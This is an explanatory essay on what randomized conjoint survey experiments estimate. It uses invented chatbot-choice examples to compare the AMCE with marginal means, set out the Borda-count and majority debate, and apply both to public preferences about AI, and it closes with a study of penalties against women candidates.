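# What randomized conjoint experiments can and cannot tell us about public values for AI

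## How a conjoint experiment works and what it estimates

A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment in which people choose between options, or rate them, while the researcher randomly assigns each option's features. The researcher compares how often people pick options with and without a given feature to estimate how much that feature affects the choice. Market researchers have used related methods since the 1970s to design products, and political scientists began using conjoint experiments widely after 2014 to study votes, immigration and public policy. More recently, researchers have used them to study artificial intelligence, asking which hiring software applicants would accept, which regulations citizens would back, and how a chatbot should treat its user. Some of these researchers hope to give the results to the people who build and govern AI systems. Whether the results are suited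 to that use depends on exactly what the experiment estimates.

### A choice between two chatbots

Suppose a survey company shows a respondent the following pair and asks which of the two assistants she would rather use.

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before it does something for you | Asks first | Acts without asking |
| When it is unsure of an answer | Says so | Answers as if sure |
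| Your conversations | Reports threats of violence to the police | Keeps everything private |

Each row of the table is an attribute, a feature that varies. The values an attribute can take are its levels, and each column, with one level for every attribute, is a profile. Three attributes with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible chatbots. A computer fills each of the table's six cells by choosing one of the two levels at random, with equal probability. The respondent must then pick one of the two chatbots. Researchers call this a forced choice because she cannot answer "neither" or "no opinion". The computer then fills in the table again for the next pair.

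Real studies of AI look much like this. In the experiment behind *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents made eight comparisons, each between two hiring systems described by six attributes. The researchers drew the levels independently and with equal probability, and required only that the two systems differ on at least one attribute. Without such a rule, one pair in eight in the chatbot task would show the same chatbot twice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences about AI regulation, has the same number of attributes and levels as the invented task. Its three attributes have two levels each, which gives eight possible regulatory packages.

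Many experiments also ask for a rating. The hiring study had respondents score the acceptability of each system on a five-point scale after choosing. Unlike a forced choice, a rating can show that a person likes both options or dislikes both. But having to choose may push people to think harder about trade-offs, as Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues point out in *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2019). The two measures often agree, but not always. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), the article that gave the method its present form in political science, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto had 311 Americans compare invented presidential candidates. Candidates with an income of $5.1 million were rated slightly lower than candidates who earned $32,000, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but won about as many of the head-to-head choices, so the choices alone would not have revealed the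 lower ratings. Treger observes in *Changing the lens* (2025) that many studies still use or report only the forced choice.

The difference matters for AI. A respondent who thinks no chatbot should act without asking or pass conversations to the police may find both profiles in the table above unacceptable, but the data will still record a preference for one of them.

### Why the levels are random

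Real products combine many features. A company whose chatbot asks before acting may also charge more, have a better-known name and promise more privacy. If its users are happier, we can't tell from that alone which of these features pleases them. Ordinary survey experiments often have the same problem. Hainmueller and colleagues discuss an earlier study of attitudes to immigration in which the researchers varied the ethnicity of an immigrant in a news story by changing his face, name and country of origin. Respondents may also have inferred differences in education, language or religion from those cues, and the design cannot separate these effects, which statisticians call "aliased".

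One solution is to vary a single feature, such as whether a survey describes immigrants as "high skilled" or "low skilled". But then each survey tests only one feature, and people may weigh that feature differently when they see it alone than when they see it with others.

Setting each feature by coin toss solves the problem another way. Among the chatbots that ask before acting, about half say when they are unsure and about half keep conversations private. The same is true of the chatbots that act without asking, and both groups face the same mix of rivals. If respondents pick the asking chatbots more often, the reason must be either the asking or chance.

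Randomization can separate the effects of only those attributes that appear in the table. A respondent who reads "reports threats of violence to the police" may conclude that the company also stores everything she types, and her reaction to the storage will then count as a reaction to the reporting. Adding a row about storage would address this problem, but it would make the table longer and might make respondents less attentive.

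### The average marginal component effect

The quantity that most of these studies report is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced. It is the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level to another level. For the chatbots, take "acts without asking" as the reference. The AMCE of asking first is then the result of an imaginary calculation:

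1. Fix a rival chatbot, and fix how our own chatbot handles uncertainty and privacy. Find the share of people who would choose our chatbot over the rival if it asked first, find the share who would choose it if it acted without asking, and subtract.
2. Do the same for every other combination of rival and remaining attributes. With eight rivals and four settings of the two remaining attributes, that makes 32 differences.
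3. Average the 32 differences, weighting each by how often the experiment produces that combination.

In symbols, let $Y_i(\text{asks}, a, b)$ be 1 if respondent $i$ would choose a chatbot that asks first, has the other attributes $a$ and faces the rival $b$, and 0 if she would not. Then

$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p(a,b)\; \mathbb{E}_i\big[\,Y_i(\text{asks},a,b) - Y_i(\text{acts},a,b)\,\big].$$

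The formula averages over three things: respondents ($\mathbb{E}_i$), the profile's own other attributes (the sum over $a$), and the opposing profile (the sum over $b$). The average over opposing profiles is easy to overlook because compact notation often doesn't show it separately. For example, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) correctly combines it with the average over respondents in a single expectation. The weights $p(a,b)$ are the profile distribution, and under coin tosses they are all equal. Real chatbots do not come in equal proportions, so an AMCE weighted to match the market could differ from the one in the survey.

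No one can carry out step 1 directly, because a respondent cannot face the same choice for the first time twice, once with a chatbot that asks and once with one that doesn't. Random assignment makes the step unnecessary. Hainmueller and colleagues proved that, when the researcher draws an attribute independently of all the others, we can get an unbiased estimate by taking the share of profiles people chose among those with the level and subtracting the share they chose among those with the reference level.

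Here are invented results for 100 respondents who each made four choices, giving 400 choices and 800 profiles. For simplicity, each of the eight chatbots appears exactly 100 times.

| Before acting | When unsure | Conversations | Times shown | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | Says so | Private | 100 | 74 |
| Asks | Says so | Reports threats | 100 | 70 |
| Asks | Does not say | Private | 100 | 56 |
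| Asks | Does not say | Reports threats | 100 | 52 |
| Acts | Says so | Private | 100 | 56 |
| Acts | Says so | Reports threats | 100 | 48 |
| Acts | Does not say | Private | 100 | 26 |
| Acts | Does not say | Reports threats | 100 | 18 |

Respondents chose the chatbots that ask first 252 times out of 400 (74 + 70 + 56 + 52), or 63%. They chose the others 148 times out of 400, or 37%. The AMCE of asking first is the difference, 26 percentage points. The same arithmetic gives 24 points for saying when it is unsure (62% against 38%) and 6 points for keeping conversations private (53% against 47%).

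The 63% and the 37% have a name of their own. A marginal mean is the share of profiles with a given level that respondents choose, averaged over all the other attributes:

$$\text{MM}(\text{asks}) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid \text{the profile asks first}\,].$$

When people choose between two profiles, each profile is chosen 50% of the time on average, because one profile in every pair wins. A level therefore helps a profile if its marginal mean is above 50% and hurts it if the mean is below 50%. When people rate profiles instead, the marginal mean is the average rating of profiles that have the level.

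The 63% is an average over all rivals, including those that match the chatbot on asking, so it differs from the share of choices that asking wins against not asking. In half of the tasks both chatbots ask, or neither does, so this attribute cannot determine which one wins. Suppose that exactly 200 of the 400 tasks pair an asking chatbot with one that acts without asking, and that in another 100 tasks both chatbots ask. Those 100 tasks produce 100 winners that ask, whatever people think of asking. Asking chatbots win 252 times in total, which leaves 152 wins in the 200 direct contests, or 76%. The same invented data therefore yield an AMCE of 26 points, a marginal mean of 63% and a direct win rate of 76%. All three are correct, and a newspaper could put any of them in a headline.

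Averaging over the profile's other attributes can also hide differences. In rows of the table that differ only in whether the chatbot asks, asking adds 18 or 22 points if the chatbot says when it is unsure, and 30 or 34 if it doesn't. This is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. Perhaps people feel that a chatbot that doesn't say when it is unsure should check with them before acting. The AMCE of 26 is the average of the four differences and equals none of them. Published experiments contain larger interactions. When Hainmueller and colleagues had Americans choose between would-be immigrants, being a doctor rather than a janitor added 22 points if the immigrant had no plans to look for work, but a statistically insignificant 7 if the immigrant already had a job contract.

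### When to prefer marginal means

With a two-level attribute, the AMCE and the marginal means carry much the same information. With three or more levels they come apart, most awkwardly when researchers compare groups of people. Suppose a chatbot could always ask, ask only about purchases, or never ask, and that the marginal means are these:

| | Always asks | Asks about purchases | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
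| Younger respondents | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| Older respondents | 55% | 45% | 50% |

Younger and older people are equally likely to choose the chatbot that always asks, but the same data can make either group seem keener on it, depending on the reference level. Relative to "never asks", the effect of always asking is 15 points among the young and 5 among the old, so the young seem keener. Relative to "asks about purchases", the effect is 0 among the young and 10 among the old, so the old seem keener.

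In *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) found this problem in published articles and warned that such comparisons can have arbitrary sign, size and significance. They recommend marginal means for describing what groups favor. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* follows this advice, reporting marginal means in the main text and AMCEs in the supplement. The AMCE is still the right quantity for the causal question of how the choice changes when one feature changes and the rest stay the same.

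### What has to hold, and how to check it

Reading the subtraction as an AMCE rests on a few assumptions, including that answers do not depend on earlier tasks. Someone who has just seen a chatbot with every virtue may judge the next pair more harshly, and the pooled estimate would then partly reflect what she remembers of earlier pairs. Hainmueller and colleagues check this by estimating each effect separately for each task. In their five-task immigration experiment, the penalty for immigrants who needed an interpreter, compared with those who spoke fluent English, ranged from 13 to 19 points across tasks, against 16 in the pooled data. A test for differences across tasks gave a p-value of about 0.52, which means that if the true effect never changed, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time.

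A test that finds no carryover is only partly reassuring, because it may be too weak to detect it. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show how weak such tests can be. They took data from a survey that asked people the same question twice, once about spending on "welfare" and once about "assistance to the poor". The wording shifted answers by about 0.28 points on a three-point scale. Liu and Zhang then added an artificial carryover effect of 0.20 points for people who saw the wordings in one order, and the standard test still did not detect it. Their theorems cover experiments with two conditions and two rounds, so the exact results do not transfer to a conjoint experiment with many attributes and tasks. But I think the same caution applies to any test whose reassuring result is a failure to reject the null hypothesis. A researcher who is still worried can analyze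 only each respondent's first task, which earlier tasks cannot have affected, but in the chatbot example this would discard three quarters of the data.

Another assumption is that a respondent would make the same choice if the left-hand and right-hand chatbots traded places. Researchers can check this by comparing effects by position. In the immigration experiment, the interpreter penalty was 15 points for the first profile and 17 for the second, a difference well within chance. Row order could also matter, because tired respondents may read the top row and skip the rest. Hainmueller and colleagues shuffled the rows between respondents and found interpreter penalties between 10 and 23 points depending on the row. They could not reject the hypothesis that the true penalty was the same in every row (p about 0.14), but the estimates vary enough that there could still be a small row effect.

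The remaining assumption is that the levels are assigned at random, which holds by design if the software works. Researchers still check for chance imbalances by testing whether different kinds of respondents happened to see different profiles. The randomization must also give every combination under study some chance of appearing. For instance, the immigration experiment excluded research scientists without any college education, so it provides no evidence about them, and its estimate of the effect of education leaves out the professions that require a degree.

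Even if every assumption holds, the estimates carry sampling error, and the 800 profiles are not independent. Choosing one chatbot in a pair means rejecting the other, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other across tasks. Analysts therefore compute margins of error with respondents, not profiles, as the units ("clustering by respondent"). Molitor and colleagues note that treating each profile as independent generally understates the uncertainty. In the invented data, privacy has a 6-point effect. If 200 tasks set a private chatbot against one that reports threats, that effect means respondents chose the private one in 112 of them. A fair coin tossed 200 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Even this calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the 200 choices as if 200 different people had made them.

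### From hotels to hiring software

The word "conjoint" comes from the mathematical psychology of the 1960s, when R. Duncan Luce, John Tukey and Amos Tversky worked on how to break complex judgments down into simpler factors. In 1971 Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea to marketing. It appealed there because asking customers about cars and hotels on paper was far easier than building prototypes, according to Bansak and colleagues' history of the method. Sociologists developed a similar method, the factorial survey, in the same decade.

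Unlike in the chatbot task, respondents in these older designs often worked through dozens of printed profiles, which the researcher had picked systematically from the full set. To generalize from so few profiles, analysts assumed a particular model of how people decide, often one without interactions between attributes, and the estimates were wrong if that model was wrong.

Computers made it easy to draw new profiles for every respondent, and the 2014 article showed what the random draws could identify without any model of how people decide. The AMCE is well defined whether people add up pros and cons or look at one attribute and ignore the rest. It can also be estimated when respondents see only a small share of the possible profiles. The candidate experiment allowed 186,624 different candidates, and its respondents judged only 3,466 profiles, which was too few to compare individual candidates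 but enough to compare all the Ivy League graduates with all the candidates who had no degree. By 2019, Bansak and colleagues had counted 124 published articles that used conjoint designs and cited the 2014 paper, more than a quarter of them about voting.

### Four claims that one number can serve

Hainmueller and colleagues ended their article by suggesting that governments could use the method as companies do, to find the policy likely to be most popular. Researchers studying AI have adopted the same goal. Writers easily slide from a modest claim to a bold one, so we should be strict about what claims a result such as the 26 points for asking first would have to support for that purpose.

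In this survey, with these attributes in these proportions, asking first raised a chatbot's chance of being chosen by an average of 26 percentage points. Randomization directly supports this modest claim about what these respondents chose, provided the checks above show no problems.

A claim about what a population would choose also requires respondents who resemble that population, or a way to correct for the differences. The 311 people in the candidate experiment were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, not a random sample of American voters. Choices in the survey must also resemble choices outside it. For example, people who choose a chatbot that asks permission in a survey may like it less when it asks forty times a day.

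Even with a perfect sample, a positive AMCE does not imply majority support, as Bansak and colleagues, three of whom wrote the 2014 article, state. The AMCE is an average that combines how many people favor a level with how strongly it sways them.

Another kind of claim uses the finding as a behavior target, a statement of how an AI system should act that developers use to train, instruct or score it. Suppose a much larger survey confirmed that people prefer, by 53% to 47%, the chatbot that keeps every conversation private. A developer who made that preference a rule would be deciding that the chatbot should keep a user's threat against a neighbor secret. The neighbor has a stake in that decision, but respondents were asked only which assistant they would rather use. To justify the rule, the developer also needs a premise about when users' preferences should settle such matters, and has to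 argue for it on grounds other than the survey.

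## When the average effect and the majority point in opposite directions

A positive AMCE does not imply majority support, and political scientists disagree about how much that matters. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) based a general critique of the AMCE on this point in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* They showed that the AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength, so a minority who strongly favor a feature can outweigh a majority who mildly dislike it. According to their opponents, they concluded that political scientists can learn little from the AMCE about the questions that interest them. Those opponents include all three inventors of the AMCE, who accept the mathematics but think the conclusion is wrong.

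### Three people and eight chatbots

The chatbot task can show how the reversal happens. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each stand for a third of the population. All three like a chatbot that says when it is unsure. Ana cares most that the chatbot asks before it acts. Ben cares most about privacy, and Chloe cares most that the chatbot reports threats of violence. Ben and Chloe find the asking slightly annoying, but so slightly that it decides their choice only when two chatbots are alike in everything else. They rank the eight possible chatbots as follows, with 1 the best:

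| Before acting | When unsure | Conversations | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | Says so | Private | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Asks | Says so | Reports threats | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Asks | Does not say | Private | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Asks | Does not say | Reports threats | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Acts | Says so | Private | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Acts | Says so | Reports threats | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Acts | Does not say | Private | 7 | 3 | 7 |
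| Acts | Does not say | Reports threats | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The rankings come from three types of voter in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, the 2023 reply by Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues. The only change is that the rankings here are of chatbots.

Suppose that a chatbot's rival is equally likely to be any of the eight, and that people choose at random between two identical chatbots. A chatbot with rank $r$ beats the $8-r$ chatbots below it and wins half the time against its own double, so its chance of winning is

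$$\frac{(8-r)+\tfrac12}{8}.$$

Ana gives the asking chatbots ranks 1 to 4, an average of 2.5, so they win 75% of the time with her. The acting chatbots have an average rank of 6.5 and win 25% of the time. The effect of asking on Ana's choices is therefore +0.50, the largest effect a two-level attribute can have under these conditions. For Ben, the asking chatbots have ranks 2, 6, 4 and 8, an average of 5, and the acting ones have an average of 4. Their chances are 43.75% and 56.25%, and the effect is −0.125. Chloe's ranks are in a different order but have the same averages, so her effect is also −0.125. The AMCE is the average over the three:

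$$\frac{0.50-0.125-0.125}{3}\approx +0.083.$$

Asking first makes a chatbot about 8 percentage points more likely to be chosen in a population where two thirds of people would rather it didn't ask.

Other common summaries have the same problem, and they are easier to misread because they look like shares of people. The marginal mean of asking is 54%, and when one chatbot asks and the other acts, respondents choose the one that asks 58% of the time. A journalist could report either figure as "most people want chatbots to ask first", when the true share is 33%.

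Keeping conversations private has an effect of +0.50 on Ben's choices and −0.50 on Chloe's, which cancel. Its AMCE is therefore about +4 points, all from Ana's mild preference. That is half the AMCE of asking, even though Ana and Ben, two thirds of the population, prefer privacy.

### The link to the Borda count

The calculation above is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it. Ana gives her favorite chatbot 7 points and her least favorite 0. The four asking chatbots together get 22 points from Ana and 12 each from Ben and Chloe, for a total of 46. The four acting chatbots get 6, 16 and 16, for a total of 38. Asking leads by 8 points, or two thirds of a point per chatbot per person. Dividing that by the eight possible rivals gives 0.083 again.

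Abramson and colleagues proved that the AMCE is proportional to the difference in Borda scores when the researcher draws all levels independently and with equal probability. Bansak and colleagues extended the proof to experiments in which some levels are more common than others or tend to occur together. Their version replaces the Borda score with the number of wins a profile can expect against randomly drawn rivals, and it requires only that the two profiles in a pair be independent of each other. A rule against showing identical profiles, like the one in the hiring study, breaks this condition, but Bansak and colleagues consider the effect negligible in most experiments because identical pairs are so rare. The effect is a little larger with only eight chatbots, where such a rule would raise the AMCE of asking from 8.3 to 9.5 points.

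The link to Borda also shows that "strength" here means only how far a feature moves a chatbot up a person's list. Ana's +0.50 for asking doesn't measure how upset she would be if a chatbot bought the wrong plane ticket without asking. That number depends on what else the researcher put in the table. If the researcher drops the row about privacy, Ben and Chloe choose mainly on whether the chatbot admits uncertainty, and asking breaks ties more often. If the researcher drops the uncertainty row as well, they can choose only on whether the chatbot asks.

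| Rows in the table | Effect on Ana | Effect on Ben | Effect on Chloe | AMCE of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, uncertainty, privacy | +50 | −12.5 | −12.5 | +8.3 |
| Asking, uncertainty | +50 | −25 | −25 | 0 |
| Asking only | +50 | −50 | −50 | −16.7 |

The three people hold the same opinions in every row, but three researchers studying them could find that asking helps a chatbot, makes no difference, or hurts it.

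Economists have argued about this feature of the Borda count for decades. It violates Kenneth Arrow's condition of "independence of irrelevant alternatives," which requires that society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that this condition is too strict because it forbids any attention to how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker condition and proves that only the Borda count satisfies it together with several standard axioms. Nitzan and Nitzan's *Balancing Democracy* favors majority rule. It compares how far majority rule can be expected to erode attention to strength of preference with how far the Borda count can be expected to erode respect for majorities, and finds that majority rule erodes its principle less. Better statistics therefore can't settle the choice between an average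 effect and a majority, because it is partly a choice between principles.

### The reply: people vote for whole candidates

Bansak and colleagues defend the AMCE as a measure of an attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote. This interpretation requires that the respondents be a random sample of the voters and that the profiles resemble the candidates who run. An AMCE of −0.02 for male candidates then means that a randomly selected man would on average get 2 percentage points less of the vote than a randomly selected woman. This holds whether or not voters agree or attributes interact, and under any rule for turning votes into seats. In the chatbot example, an asking chatbot would get 54.2% of the votes on average and an acting one 45.8%, and the difference is the AMCE.

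They also argue that election researchers usually want to know about vote shares. In their review of 82 articles on voting, published in four journals between 2015 and 2019, 87% had vote shares or the individual-level equivalent among their main outcomes. Every average treatment effect mixes direction and strength. A drug that saves a few lives can improve average long-term health even if it gives many more people temporary side effects, and doctors still find the average useful.

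Their best argument for counting the strength of preferences is an example about left-handed politicians. Suppose voters would prefer a candidate who shares their handedness, all else being equal. Since most people are right-handed, the majority for right-handed candidates would be overwhelming, perhaps larger than for any policy. But candidates always differ in ways that matter more, so hardly anyone would change their vote because of handedness. The AMCE of right-handedness would therefore be near zero, which is more informative than the majority for anyone trying to understand elections.

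The chatbot example supports this argument. There are 16 possible contests between a chatbot that asks and one that acts. In four of them the chatbots differ in nothing else, and acting wins each by two votes to one. Asking wins 10 of the other 12, because Ana always votes for it and either Ben or Chloe joins her whenever the asking chatbot suits one of them better on privacy or uncertainty. Asking therefore wins 10 of the 16 contests, even though two of the three voters prefer acting when all else is equal. Which result matters depends on whether people are choosing between whole chatbots or deciding only whether a chatbot should ask.

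We can count the contests in this small example, but in real data a candidate's chance of winning a majority is much harder to estimate than the AMCE. With eight two-level attributes, there are more than 16,000 possible contests between a woman and a man, and 1,000 respondents doing 20 tasks each would give barely one choice per contest. The analyst would have to model the rest, which Bansak and colleagues think is feasible.

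They are much more pessimistic about estimating the share of people who prefer a level, because this means classifying each respondent from a handful of her own choices. In an experiment with eight tasks, Ben would see about four that compare a chatbot that asks with one that acts. He decides mostly on privacy, so he chooses the asking chatbot in 6 of the 16 possible contests, or 37.5% of the time. Over four such tasks, he has only about a 52% chance of choosing acting more often than asking, with about a 33% chance of splitting evenly and a 15% chance of choosing asking more often. An analyst who classifies people by counting their choices, and tosses a coin for ties, would conclude that about 54% of the population favors asking. More respondents would not help, because the problem is the small number of choices per person.

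For researchers who want this share, Bansak and colleagues suggest other designs, such as asking people directly about the attribute. Asking directly is sensible, but it loses the advantage of showing the attribute alongside others.

### Ganter's head-to-head comparisons

Ganter (2021) raises a different objection in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*. Researchers use conjoint experiments to learn how an attribute affects a profile's chance of selection and to learn what people prefer, and Ganter argues that the AMCE suits only the first purpose. Ganter reviewed 61 articles from six political science journals and found none that asked purely about selection. Fifty-two were about preferences, and nine were mixed, such as a study that started from the fact that lawmakers are richer than their voters and then tested whether voters prefer rich politicians. Yet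 almost all 61 used the AMCE or something derived from it.

This is compatible with the 87% in the reply because the two reviews counted different things. Bansak and colleagues looked at the outcomes that voting researchers measure, with or without conjoint experiments, while Ganter looked at the questions that conjoint researchers ask. Sorting questions this way takes judgment, and another reader might classify some articles differently, but the imbalance is large enough that Ganter's main point would probably still hold. It also applies to much AI research, since studies of what the public wants from chatbots are usually about preferences.

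Ganter's technical objection is that the AMCE also depends on "compositional effects", which have nothing to do with preferences. One source is ties, in which both profiles have the same level of an attribute, so it cannot affect the choice. If an attribute has $k$ equally common levels, the AMCE between two of them cannot exceed $1-1/k$. The limit is 50 percentage points with two levels and 80 with five, even if every respondent chooses on that attribute alone. A chart that ranks attributes by their largest AMCE can therefore favor those with more levels. This problem does not affect comparisons among the two-level attributes in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

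A third level of an attribute can also make the AMCE disagree with the direct comparison. Suppose chatbots that always ask win 55% of their contests with chatbots that ask only about purchases, and 60% of those with chatbots that never ask. Purchases-only chatbots, meanwhile, win 80% of their contests with those that never ask. If the three levels are equally common, the AMCE of always asking relative to asking only about purchases is about −3 points. Always asking wins the direct contest, but purchases-only chatbots win more often on average because they do much better against chatbots that never ask.

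Ganter's remedy starts from the tasks in which the two profiles have different levels. For each pair of levels, the analyst estimates how often one is chosen over the other and subtracts 50%. Ganter calls the average of a level's figures against the other levels its average component preference. Even this average would rank the purchases-only chatbots first in the example above, so researchers who care about a particular comparison should report its head-to-head figure.

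However, the remedy does not help resolve the dispute about majorities. When an attribute has two levels and the researcher draws it independently of the others, the average component preference equals the AMCE. Asking wins 58.3% of its direct contests, and subtracting 50 gives 8.3 points, the same as the AMCE. Bansak and colleagues note that Ganter's quantity also combines the direction of preferences with their strength. It removes the effect of ties but still gives Ana's strong preference more weight than Ben's weak one.

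### Estimating what individuals and groups prefer

Researchers can separate the direction of preferences from their strength only by looking at individuals, or at least at groups who think alike. Zhirkov, Neuner and Scholten observe in *Marginal Component Effects as Measures of Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that the debate has been entirely about averages, although only individual-level data can answer many of the questions it raised. Several recent methods are designed to extract such data.

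Researchers traditionally split the sample, say by age or party, and estimate the AMCE in each part. This would separate Ana from Ben and Chloe only if the researcher happened to choose a trait that distinguishes her from them. Trying many splits makes false positives more likely, and each part contains less data. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) compares frequentist, Bayesian and machine-learning methods for finding differences between subgroups, partly because ordinary experiments have limited statistical power even before researchers divide the sample.

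In *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2025), Goplerud, Imai and Pashley use the data to sort respondents into a few groups whose members react to the attributes in similar ways. Their model estimates each group's reactions together with the personal traits that predict who belongs to it, and merges attribute levels that seem to have similar effects. They applied it to an experiment in which 1,407 American adults each judged five pairs of immigrants. The original researchers had run 13 separate subgroup analyses. On average, the immigrant's country of origin made little difference except for Iraq, but the model found a group with relatively high levels of prejudice who appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries. This approach is useful, but it assumes that a few groups describe the population well, and each group's result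 is still an average over its members.

*Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) goes further and estimates how preferences are distributed across the whole population. Hainmueller also co-wrote the reply that said it was infeasible to estimate the share of people who prefer a level. The new method estimates this share by also assuming that each respondent attaches a weight to each level and is more likely to choose the profile with the higher total. A neural network predicts these weights from the respondent's recorded characteristics. *sconjoint*, the software that implements the method, can then calculate how many respondents have a positive weight on asking first.

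This works only if the characteristics in the survey predict preferences. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have the same age, education and politics, the network will give them the same weights, and only their own choices can tell them apart. The software's guide, in a chapter called *Estimands*, offers rules of thumb for what a design can support:

| What the researcher wants to know | Tasks per respondent | Share of the variation in preferences that recorded traits explain |
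|---|---|---|
| AMCEs and average vote shares | Any reasonable number | No minimum |
| Share of people who prefer a level | At least 5 | At least 35% |
| One respondent's preferences | At least 8 | At least 55% |
| One respondent's trade-offs, such as willingness to pay | At least 10, with 5,000 or more respondents | At least 55% |

The AI regulation study gave each respondent nine tasks, which is enough for the third row. But there is reason to doubt that the characteristics researchers usually record explain half of the variation in what people want from AI, because many people have only just formed a view on the subject. The guide also labels its check of these conditions experimental, because nobody has yet validated the check against the full set of simulations in the paper.

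Even in a design that meets the conditions, if respondents do few tasks, the method pulls each person's estimated weights toward the prediction for people with similar traits. This makes the estimated spread of opinion narrower than the real one. In the chatbot example, it could turn Ben's mild dislike of asking into mild approval, an error that a researcher looking for a hidden majority needs to avoid. The guide recommends running the analysis with and without this adjustment, and reporting only population averages if the conclusion changes.

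Another option is to collect more information from each person. Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, had respondents rank several profiles at a time. Ranking four profiles implies six pairwise comparisons, compared with one in an ordinary task. In their experiments, standard errors fell by 12 to 13% with three profiles per task and by up to 55% with six. The method assumes that people rank consistently and that the other profiles on the screen do not affect how they compare any two. Fewer than a quarter of the checks found violations of the second assumption even with six profiles, and leaving out the violators hardly changed the estimates.

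Robinson and colleagues designed their method to estimate the same AMCE more precisely, so by itself it does not show what the majority prefers. But the rankings provide more of the information needed to classify individuals. With only eight possible chatbots, a patient respondent could rank them all, and the researcher could read her preferences from the list. Robinson and colleagues recommend ranking four profiles at a time, so in practice ranking all eight would take several rounds.

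### Which number to use when there is no election

The vote-share argument also applies outside elections. Bansak and colleagues point out that the AMCE measures an attribute's average effect on other kinds of choices too. A company that wants to know whether asking first would win it customers is in much the same position as a candidate. People choose a whole chatbot, so a feature that would make Ana switch products is worth more to the company than one that Ben and Chloe barely notice. If the survey's profiles resemble the products on the market, the AMCE is the right measure for the company's question.

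A developer who has already built the chatbot and must decide whether it should ask first faces a different choice, because nothing else about the product changes. Such all-else-equal comparisons almost never occur in elections, but they occur with every software update. In the example, two thirds of users would prefer the version that doesn't ask, so an AMCE of +8 points would mislead the developer about what most users want.

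This share is easy to estimate with a different design. The researcher can show each respondent two chatbots that differ only in whether they ask, and vary their shared features across respondents. Ana would choose the one that asks, Ben and Chloe the one that doesn't, and the percentage of people choosing each would be the estimate. Each respondent would need only one task. If some people like asking in one kind of chatbot and dislike it in another, the result is an average over the kinds shown, and the researcher should report results for each kind separately.

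The majority's view may still be a poor reason to stop asking for confirmation. A confirmation question takes Ben a few seconds, while an action Ana did not approve might cost her real money. Researchers can't use the strength of preference that the AMCE picks up to weigh her losses against his irritation, because it depends on the other rows in the table and would change if one were removed. They would need to ask about the losses and the irritation directly, or observe them.

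In this case the developer may be able to avoid the problem with a setting that each user controls. Ana can turn the questions on, Ben and Chloe can turn them off, and nobody has to add up their preferences. The survey would then be useful mainly for choosing the default.

Reporting threats of violence is harder, because the people who make threats would be the first to switch the reporting off. Somebody therefore has to choose one policy for everyone. Ben and Chloe each care more about this than about anything else in the table, but they want opposite things. Ana cares about it least, and her mild preference creates the two-thirds majority. A reader who saw only that majority could conclude that the public has made up its mind, while one who saw only the AMCE of +4 points for privacy could conclude that the public hardly cares.

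## How unrealistic profiles change the answer: women candidates in the United States

In the last example, the AMCE of asking first changed when the researcher dropped a row from the table, but it can also change when the rows stay the same and their levels appear in different proportions. Most researchers make all levels equally common, so respondents judge many products, policies or people that are rare outside the survey. A study of women running for office in the United States shows how much this can matter, because other researchers later estimated what it would have found with realistic candidates.

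### The original experiment

Ono and Burden (2017), in *The Contingent Effects of Candidate Sex on Voter Choice*, asked whether American voters penalize women even when they know a lot about the candidates. In March 2016, 1,583 adults from an online panel each judged five pairs of invented candidates for president and five for the House of Representatives. The candidates varied on 13 attributes, including sex, party, race, experience, a personality trait, a poll rating and positions on four issues. These attributes could be combined into almost ten million different candidates, all equally likely to appear.

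Being female lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 1.25 percentage points on average. The penalty was 2.4 points in presidential contests and about zero in congressional ones. When only contests between a man and a woman are counted, the overall penalty was about twice as large, 2.5 points.

Ono and Burden concluded that some voters simply prefer men as presidents, which economists call taste-based discrimination. In statistical discrimination, people instead use a candidate's sex to guess at something else they care about, such as the candidate's views on defense. Ono and Burden argued that respondents had no need to guess because the profiles listed each candidate's views and experience.

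The effect of a candidate's gender may also depend on context. Republican respondents penalized women by 2.8 points when both candidates belonged to the same party, as in a primary, but showed no clear penalty when their parties differed.

### Removing the strangest candidates

The experiment assigned each position on abortion with equal probability, so two thirds of its Republican candidates were pro-choice or neutral. Later researchers classified 296 Republican members of Congress and found that one was pro-choice and two were neutral.

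Ono and Burden knew that voters seldom meet some of the kinds of candidates in their experiment, and gave the example of a black Republican woman who is pro-choice and wants to raise taxes. They looked for candidates who contradicted their party on all four issues and found at least one in 856 of the 15,830 pairs (5.4%). Respondents spent, if anything, slightly longer on these pairs than on the others. Without these pairs, the penalty for women was still about 1.2 points.

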